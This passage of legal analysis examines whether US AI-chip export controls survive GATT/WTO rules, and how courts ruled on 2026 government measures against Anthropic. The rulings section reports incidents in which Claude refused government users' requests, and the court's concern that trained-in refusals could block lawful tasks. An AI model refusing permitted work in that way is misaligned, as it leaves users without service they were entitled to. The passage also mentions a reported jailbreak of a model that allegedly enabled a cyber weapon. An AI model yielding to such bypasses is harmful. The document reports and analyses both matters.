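In the Georgetown law journal article *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) finds the legality of the controls "a surprisingly close call". Jaffe considers it uncertain both whether they breach the GATT and whether Article XXI would excuse a breach.

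China's stronger claim is under Article XI, which bans export restrictions other than duties, taxes and charges, and mentions "export licences". A rule under which BIS normally refuses licences for China seems to fit these words. Jaffe hesitates because no panel has applied the article to security controls. The United States could argue that the drafters meant only the licences a government uses to allocate a quota.

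Panels have read Article XI more broadly than that. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had restricted chip exports by taking up to three months to issue licences. A later panel, in a case against India, held that any import licence a government has discretion to refuse is a restriction. WTO members must notify all their quantitative restrictions and name the provision that justifies each one, and the WTO's guide lists Article XXI among the possible justifications. This implies that Article XI covers security controls, since they would otherwise need no justification.

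Jaffe finds some support for the United States in a panel ruling on Chinese raw materials. The panel accepted that a licence is lawful if it only carries out a restriction that another GATT provision allows and officials do not have undefined discretion to refuse it. But this reasoning would help the United States only if its security defence succeeded.

China also relies on Article I, which requires a state that gives an advantage to exports for one country to give the same advantage to like exports for every other member. In its complaint, China points out that BIS presumes approval for some destinations and refusal for Chinese buyers. Jaffe considers this claim weak because governments have hardly ever tested it. When Czechoslovakia raised it in 1949, Cuba's delegate said the question "did not require an answer" because the United States had justified its controls under Article XXI. South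 Korea made a similar claim in 2019 against Japanese controls on materials, but withdrew the case in 2023 without a ruling.

Jaffe also finds it significant that the United States, the European Union and Japan did not invoke Article I against China's limits on rare earth exports. That is weak evidence, because China's quotas applied to all destinations, so there was no discrimination between countries to challenge. The lack of precedent shows that governments avoided the question. A panel that followed the text would probably find a breach of both articles, so the outcome would depend on Article XXI.

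### Goods that supply a military establishment

The United States' best defence is the arms heading in Article XXI(b). Besides weapons, it covers trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". The heading applies in peacetime, and no panel has interpreted it. The panel in the Hong Kong origin marking case noted that this heading, unlike the one on emergencies, does not refer to the gravity of a situation.

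The difficulty is how far "indirectly" extends. An American official defended the controls of the late 1940s as covering goods that would contribute to "the military potential" of other countries. Czechoslovakia replied that practically everything could be an element of war potential, while the GATT referred only to military establishments. The objection is more pressing for AI chips, because the same processor can train a model that guides drones or one that translates novels.

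Ikeda's *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)* (2021) suggests that, to decide whether this provision covers an export control, a panel should consider how likely the item is to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive it is, how widely people use it, and whether the state imposing the control faces military tension.

The answers are mixed for AI chips. Jaffe cites a Reuters report that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the American ban, so diversion is a real risk. The two countries also have clear military tensions, especially over Taiwan. But the chips have an enormous civilian market, which counts against the United States. Jaffe concludes that the heading would probably cover even a ban on commercial chips.

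The words "for the purpose of" make this less certain than Jaffe suggests. They refer to the purpose of the trade, not every use a buyer might make of the goods. A sale of chips to an online shop that wants to recommend shoes does not have a military purpose, even if someone might later resell the chips to the army. "Indirectly" covers a front company, and perhaps a cloud provider that rents its computers to the army, but it is harder to apply to every data centre in China.

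The United States could reply that the heading covers any action "relating to" military traffic. If inspectors cannot tell front companies from real customers, a general ban may be the only practical way to stop that traffic. The ban's legality would then depend on how well checks on buyers work, and a panel could examine that without judging American strategy.

### Emergency and plausibility

The United States would have more difficulty with the emergency heading. The origin marking panel required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, but the United States and China still bargain over the controls themselves, which governments close to a breakdown do not usually do. In September 2025 the United States extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then agreed to suspend the extension for a year in exchange for China easing its export controls on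 critical minerals.

If the arms heading applied, the controls would probably pass the plausibility test. In December 2024 Matthew Axelrod, then a senior Commerce Department official, said they were meant to impede China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction programmes and its ability to repress human rights. Advanced chips are useful for at least military modernisation.

China argues that the real aim of the controls is to preserve America's technological lead, and quotes ECRA's policy statement on maintaining American "leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing". This is good evidence of an economic motive, but a measure with mixed motives can still pass the plausibility test. To succeed, China would need to identify chips whose restriction served no credible military purpose, or conduct by the American government that contradicted its stated reason.

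### Licences in return for a share of sales

American policy since August 2025 has given China some of that evidence. Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, agreed that month to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in China in return for export licences. The government had restricted both chips a few months earlier on security grounds. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Later in August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation to put the payment into effect.

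In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the United States. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and AMD's MI325X and began considering applications case by case. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers have procedures to keep the chips from the military. The rule limits total shipments of each chip to half of its American sales. The legal website Lawfare calculates that China could still buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what its own factories are expected to make in 2026. The government arranged to collect its 25% as an import tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on the way to China.

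The administration argues that the H20 was, in Trump's word, "obsolete", and that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology instead of Huawei's. On this view, the sales are safe and the payment benefits taxpayers. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected to the 2025 deal because it gave the government an incentive to license technology that would improve China's AI. Lawyers also pointed out that ECRA forbids fees for licence applications and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Collecting the money as an import tariff may have been a way around both problems.

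Neither account proves that the original restrictions were a pretext. A government may change its mind about a chip as better ones appear, and the US government still restricted Nvidia's most advanced chips. But the 25% payment does nothing for security, because an H200 that would help the Chinese army helps it just as much after Nvidia has paid. If the chip would not help the army, the security reason for restricting it no longer applies. The checks on customers and the limit on volume are easier to explain as security measures.

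Replacing a ban with a charge would change the WTO case. Article XI does not cover duties and charges, so China would have to rely more on Article I, which applies to export charges as well as licences. The United States would then have to connect the charge, not only the licence, to the supply of a military establishment. It could do so if the charge were high enough to keep most chips out of China, but the government expected to earn money from the sales.

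The trade truce raises a similar doubt. In *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a 2025 briefing on the rule's end, the law firm Jenner & Block anticipated that new chip restrictions might give the United States leverage in trade negotiations. A government can sincerely fear a military use and still trade away part of a restriction to get minerals its army needs. But it loses credibility each time it exchanges a restriction for something unrelated to the danger.

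### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States first used export controls to cut off access to an AI model in June 2026. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the 30-day term as even lighter than an earlier version of the plan.

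Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company now needed a licence to give access to any foreign national, including its own employees, whether abroad or inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

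Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It said that the demonstration revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, as told by former White House AI adviser David Sacks. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Both sides had an interest in their version, and the government published no evidence that would let an outsider choose between them.

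The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. One was a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but the law firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

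The worldwide scope has some justification, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a computer in Canada. The order would probably have passed a plausibility test. Under a necessity test, the government would have had to explain why it could not accept identity checks on users or a block on the hacking functions alone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. The exemptions showed that a narrower order was workable, though the government may have needed the two weeks after the original order to work out whom it could safely exempt.

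### Is using a model an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously held that using software remotely is a service, not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the cloud industry relies on. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

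*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, focuses on the term "release". Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

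The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a rival model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. With enough access, the rival can gain much of the original model's ability. The essay compares this to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is legally sound but less convincing as policy, because distillation may be a cheaper way to copy a valuable system.

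Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use a cyber weapon. This would justify controls on those answers, but it would justify a complete ban only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the fact in dispute.

Legion, a litigation technology company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, challenged the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Because ECRA excludes ordinary review, Legion had to show that the government lacked the power to issue the order, and the order's novelty gave it an unusually good argument. But on 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either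 model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and the models returned on 1 July. A government can impose and withdraw such an order before a court can rule, and customers lose the service in the meantime.

Some observers suspected a motive other than security. Just Security noted that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein also mentioned reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. A court could infer bad faith from unequal treatment of similar products, but it would need to know how similar the models were.

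### The unpublished testing framework

The order against Anthropic made government requests to other developers less voluntary. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. The administration approved a general release in July, according to press reports cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank, a critic of the administration, argues that companies can't freely refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the programme an involuntary approval system.

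Courts would probably be quick to block a formal compulsory licensing scheme that had no basis in statute, as another article in Just Security had argued before the letter to Anthropic. But a company that agrees to delay a release has no order to challenge, and the government can rely on the threat of an "is informed" letter without sending one. Informal pressure therefore avoids judicial review more completely than ECRA does.

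The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' analysis, so the two assessments are not independent.

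As with intelligence agencies' internal rules, the need to keep the exact tests secret does not justify hiding the deadlines, the definition of a covered model or the process for contesting a decision. Without this information, a developer cannot tell whether officials are treating it the same way as its competitors.

A nonprofit ethics watchdog has sued the administration in federal court in Washington for failing to hand over information about what the watchdog calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If the watchdog wins, developers could compare the government's requests with its own rules, but they would still need a court with the power to enforce those rules.

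## Two American rulings on a security designation of an AI company

The Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 order against Anthropic before any court could rule on it. Courts did rule on an earlier security measure against the company. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. A federal judge in California held one designation unlawful in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September by two votes to one.

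In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the mostly undisputed background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Despite these restrictions, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

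That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal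 determinations on 3 March.

### Two statutes with different definitions

Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code comes from a 2010 law, which Congress passed because it worried that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack through their components. The section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them.

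Section 4713 of title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to the heads of federal agencies. Its definition covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, instead of "an adversary" who may "subvert" it. Both definitions work like the listed circumstances in a trade treaty, but a court can check much more when the definition requires an "adversary".

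The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name for itself, explains the conditions that section 4713 attaches:

- The agency head must make a written determination that the exclusion is needed to reduce a supply chain risk to national security.
- The determination must also find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
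- The supplier must first receive notice and a chance to respond, but the agency head can temporarily delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.
- The supplier can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of being notified, and no other court can review the exclusion.

Section 3252 requires the same two findings. It does not require notice to the supplier, but the secretary must tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not be enough. Disputes under the section can go to an ordinary trial court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

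Neither statute contains the words "it considers", which protect a government's judgment under Article XXI of the GATT. Both leave the first decision to an official, but as written they require necessity, the strictest of the usual tests.

### What the California judge found

The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

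The government's original technical argument did not hold up during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that a model installed on Pentagon systems is static, and that the company cannot see what users type into it, alter it or switch it off. It can only offer a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government did not contest this. In a second declaration, a week after his warning, Michael discussed only the risk in future versions. By the summer the government's case was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

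Lin replied that many defence suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left the government's loss of trust, which it attributed largely to Anthropic's public criticism.

Lin found several signs that security was a pretext:

- Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.
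- On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".
- In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity work.
- Michael produced his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, and no earlier government document in the record identified a supply chain risk.

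The first of these is weaker than it looks, because a government can depend on a product and still distrust the company that makes it, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious. The email is much harder to explain, because a better contract would not have protected the Pentagon if Michael really feared that Anthropic would secretly poison its model.

The government argued that it would hardly have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. But officials prepared a public punishment while the private talks were going reasonably well, which suggested to Judge Lin that it was the publicity that had angered them.

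**Speech.** Once Anthropic had shown that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without them. The government argued that the company's refusal to change the contract was reason enough. Lin rejected this because the same two limits had caused no security concern for two years, and because Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin distinguished a 2026 case in which a federal appeals court had upheld an executive order on security grounds despite hostile remarks in accompanying talking points, because here the hostile language was in the orders themselves.

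At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to some kind of hearing before the government declares it a danger and bars it from public contracts. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin found no urgency that excused this, and noted that Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of how Claude works. The judge relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's ruling nine days earlier on Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That court required advance notice and disclosure of the unclassified evidence unless the government showed a particular need for speed.

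Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, which meant that a supplier openly insisting on contract terms was not an adversary. The Pentagon had also ignored the statute's safeguards. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his letters to Congress left out the required discussion of such measures. The Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, not by the official negotiating the contract.

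The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude. The government objected that this would not cover Anthropic's work as a subcontractor, but Michael had not raised that concern in his memorandum, and ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it.

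Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products. It had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Lin could therefore stop agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and procedurally unfair, but not because the president lacked the power to give it. If a future president gave a similar order in more neutral language and after a hearing, it would be harder to challenge.

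The judge held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

### What the D.C. Circuit found

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that section 4713 covers, and it gave three reasons. First, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks. Second, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Third, a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

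In the California case, Lin mainly examined whether Anthropic would secretly sabotage a model after promising to supply it. The majority was concerned with a different danger, that a model would refuse some requests because its maker openly designed it to. Anthropic trains Claude to weigh values such as privacy and political freedom, so Claude might decline a lawful intelligence task even if nobody at the company interfered. Evidence that Anthropic cannot access an installed model does not address that concern, because the model's training could still lead it to refuse.

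The reasoning fits the words "any person" and "manipulate" reasonably well, but it has no clear limit. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. If such training is enough to establish a supply chain risk, an agency head could find one in almost any commercial model and choose which company to exclude. The government could answer that Anthropic was the one that refused to promise to allow all lawful uses. That promise gives a supplier a reason to fix unwanted refusals, although signing it does not change how the model behaves.

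The two courts also drew different conclusions from what seem to be the same incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive told a software vendor of concerns about Claude's use in the overseas operation. Lin gave this little weight because Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

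On speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. The Pentagon had tolerated the company's years of policy advocacy, which supports that conclusion, but it is less convincing given that Michael listed press statements among his reasons for distrust.

The majority considered the process sufficient because the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons, then gave it a fair opportunity to contest them. Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. Anthropic also challenged the reaffirmation, and the court rejected both petitions together.

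Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statutory definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Henderson had already called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the oral argument in May, as Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

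### How far section 4713 restrained the Pentagon

The written determination was easy to supply because Hegseth had signed one. A signature makes a named official responsible, but it does not by itself show that the determination is justified.

The majority examined whether a covered risk existed, but it did not require the Pentagon to show that Claude had failed in combat or that Anthropic had ever interfered with an operation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the majority concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

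The requirement to consider less intrusive measures should have been the hardest to meet. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer said the Pentagon chose the designation because it had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that distrusts a model can simply stop buying it. Speed is a poor reason for rejecting that option, because declining to sign a contract takes no longer than designating a company. A better reason is that Claude also reached the Pentagon through other contractors, but the Pentagon could have told them not to use Claude in particular weapons or intelligence systems. The exclusion survived without a public explanation of why such an order would have been inadequate.

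The Pentagon notified Anthropic on 4 March, after making the determination, so it had to rely on the exception for urgency. But it gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Hegseth wanted the company to keep providing its services for as long as six months. A partial explanation is that a military that depends on a tool may need to stop adding to that dependence at once and still need months to replace it. That would justify an immediate freeze on new contracts, but it is less clear why the Pentagon could not have given Anthropic a week to answer a four-page memorandum.

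Review in a single court gave Anthropic a ruling on the merits, which is more than companies usually get under the export control statute. But the exclusion stayed in force during the case, and in April the same three judges refused to suspend it. They described Anthropic's loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and were unwilling to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active military conflict. The judgment came more than six months after the exclusion.

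### Statute, record and intensity of review

The two rulings disagree partly because the statutes are worded differently. Just Security had described section 3252 as a tailored power to protect the country's most sensitive military systems, and Lin read it the same way. Section 4713 did not require the government to portray Anthropic as an enemy. The majority's argument would have been harder to make under section 3252, because a supplier that states its limits in a contract is not subverting anything in the usual sense.

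But the wording cannot explain why the rulings disagree about speech, since the First Amendment applies equally to both designations. It also cannot explain their treatment of less intrusive measures, because both statutes require the same finding. If Lin had applied section 4713, the government would have avoided the argument about the word "adversary" but would probably still have lost on the other grounds.

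The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's commercial boycott, which went far beyond what either statute allows and contained the most hostile language. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. It also ruled after the Pentagon had reconsidered the matter in June, whereas the California case concerned what officials had done by early March. These differences made Anthropic's case stronger in California, especially on process.

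The two courts' evidence about the risk itself overlapped more. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the reasons the D.C. Circuit reviewed also came largely from an under secretary's memorandum. Both courts had evidence from Anthropic's chief science officer on how the company trains and restricts Claude.

Much of the remaining difference between the rulings comes from how closely the judges examined the government's reasons. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but cited a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". Lin also applied a 2019 Supreme Court ruling that requires agencies to give their genuine reasons. In that case, the Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match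 the record of how officials had decided. Lin therefore compared what officials said with what they did before and after the designation.

The D.C. Circuit majority focused on whether the facts could support the Pentagon's conclusion. At the argument, Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". A judge who takes that view will find some support for almost any fear about an AI model, because nobody can rule the danger out.

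Both courts could be partly right, because officials can punish a supplier mainly for criticising them even when it poses a real operational risk. A court has to examine both the risk and the officials' motive to avoid missing the retaliation or underestimating the risk.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, objects to the California ruling on the second ground. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The paper adds that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

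The point about intent is sound, because a developer's good intentions do not help a commander whose software refuses an order during an attack. But this argument supports replacing the supplier, which Lin's ruling allows. It does not support boycotting the supplier's unrelated business or banning it at agencies with no military role. Democratic accountability does not settle the matter either, because Congress is also accountable, and it made the power depend on written findings and, under section 3252, on a report to its own committees.

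### Pretext compared with bad faith in trade law

Most of the signs of bad faith that trade and treaty tribunals look for were present in the California case, but fewer apply to the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

| Sign of bad faith | Evidence in the California case | Does it apply to the section 4713 exclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Another kind of interest relabelled as security | Michael argued that restrictive contract terms met the legal definition of a supply chain risk | Disputed: the majority saw a real risk behind the terms |
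| No link between the measure and the danger | Trump's ban covered agencies with no role in national security | No: the exclusion covers the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Harm to outsiders | Hegseth barred military contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic | Only for work they do for the Pentagon |
| A decision by the wrong official | The contract negotiator wrote the risk assessment | No: that rule belongs to section 3252 |
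| Irrelevant grounds | Michael cited Anthropic's statements to the press | Yes, so far as the Pentagon relied on them again |
| No consideration of a narrower measure | The record contained only an assertion that none was available | Yes: section 4713 requires the same finding |

The plausibility test that WTO panels use would separate the measures in much the same way. A military could plausibly exclude a model that might refuse its orders, so the exclusion would stand. The boycott would fail the test, because forbidding a company that sells boots to the military from using Claude to answer customers' emails could not plausibly protect military networks.

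American courts see evidence that a trade panel rarely does. The strongest proof of pretext in the California case was conduct that contradicted the stated fear, and Lin knew about it because the lawsuit revealed internal emails and sworn declarations. The government filed the entire administrative record publicly, so secrecy did not limit that case. A WTO panel examining the same designation would probably have seen the social media posts and the formal letter, but might never have learned that Michael was still trying to close a deal.

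The D.C. Circuit ruling shows that strict statutory wording does not guarantee strict review. Section 4713 allows an exclusion only if it is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Austria failed under similar requirements when it tried to keep its passport printing with one company, because the EU's highest court examined each alternative and put the burden of proof on the government. The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon far more leeway. "Ample support" requires more than plausibility, but the Pentagon did not have to show that each milder option would have failed.

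### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with the California decision.

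The ruling has critics outside the company. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority used a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation, although the legislative history of the 2018 Act describes a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk.

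Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as open. The government had separately appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court in California to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

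## Compensation and retaliation when review is refused

American courts could bind the Pentagon, but a government can keep a WTO panel's ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Some trade lawyers would therefore leave security claims unreviewed and make them costly to invoke. Under this approach, called rebalancing, states that lose exports because of a security restriction would withdraw trade benefits of equal value from the state that imposed it, without any ruling on whether the restriction was lawful.

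### A complaint without a breach

The GATT already contains a remedy of this kind. Under Article XXIII, a member can complain that another member's measure has taken away a benefit the first member expected from the agreement, "whether or not it conflicts" with the rules. The American delegate mentioned this remedy, called a non-violation complaint, in 1947 to governments worried about the security exception. The United States brought such a complaint in 1996, arguing that Japan's domestic regulations cancelled out the lower tariffs Japan had promised on photographic film, but it lost.

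A state that loses a non-violation complaint can keep its measure but must negotiate an adjustment, such as lower tariffs on other goods. Norway could have argued that the American steel tariffs reduced sales it had secured through its own concessions, without calling the tariffs unlawful. Hrynkiv's *Legal and Policy Responses to National Security Measures in International Economic Law* cites a 2001 Appellate Body ruling that suggests a non-violation complaint is possible even when the exception for human health makes a measure lawful. By the same reasoning, the security exception should not prevent such a complaint either.

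Governments have rarely used the remedy, and complainants failed to meet the burden of proof in seven of the eight cases that Hrynkiv counts up to 2018. CSIS's *Straight to Rebalancing* explains that a complaint about a security measure would be difficult because the complainant must show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure when it negotiated the tariff concession. Few people expected the steel tariffs, but Article XXI and the American statute behind the tariffs already existed when governments negotiated the concessions.

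The remedy may also be weak. Article 26 of the WTO's dispute rules calls for a "mutually satisfactory adjustment" and does not mention retaliation as an option if talks fail. Trade scholars Simon Lester and Nicolas Lamp disagree about whether a complainant could still retaliate under other articles.

The United States recommends this remedy because it is supposed to keep panels from reviewing the security claim. But the special procedure applies only where a panel "determines" that the measure does not conflict with the agreement, so the panel would still have to examine whether the security measure is legal.

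An embargo raises a different problem because a country cannot retaliate by restricting imports that have already stopped. In the 1986 GATT case over American trade with Nicaragua, both governments accepted that a non-violation complaint was possible. But the embargo had stopped trade in both directions, and the panel found that no decision could restore the balance.

### Maruyama and Wolff's proposal

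Maruyama and Wolff (2023), in *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*, propose a procedure that avoids most of these obstacles. Both are former general counsels of the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), and Wolff was later a deputy director-general of the WTO. They expect a government that has publicly claimed a threat to its security to ignore any ruling against it, even if the claim is doubtful. Their main version has four steps:

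1. A state notifies the WTO that it is restricting trade for security reasons. No panel examines the claim.
2. The state negotiates compensation with the members whose trade it has harmed, for perhaps 60 days.
3. If they cannot agree, each harmed member may withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" without asking anyone's permission.
4. The first state can bring a case only to argue that the response is too large.

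The model is GATT Article XXVIII, which lets a state withdraw a tariff commitment if it compensates the countries that lose by it or accepts higher tariffs from them in return. The USMCA similarly lets a party protect its cultural industries, but the other parties may respond with measures of "equivalent commercial effect".

Suppose country A imposes a 25% tariff on steel for security reasons, and its steel purchases from country B fall from $1 billion to $600 million a year. A could offer to cut its tariffs on B's fish and furniture by enough to make up the $400 million in lost sales. If it does not, B may raise tariffs on A's goods until B's imports from A fall by $400 million. If they fall by $700 million, A can challenge the extra $300 million but not the rest.

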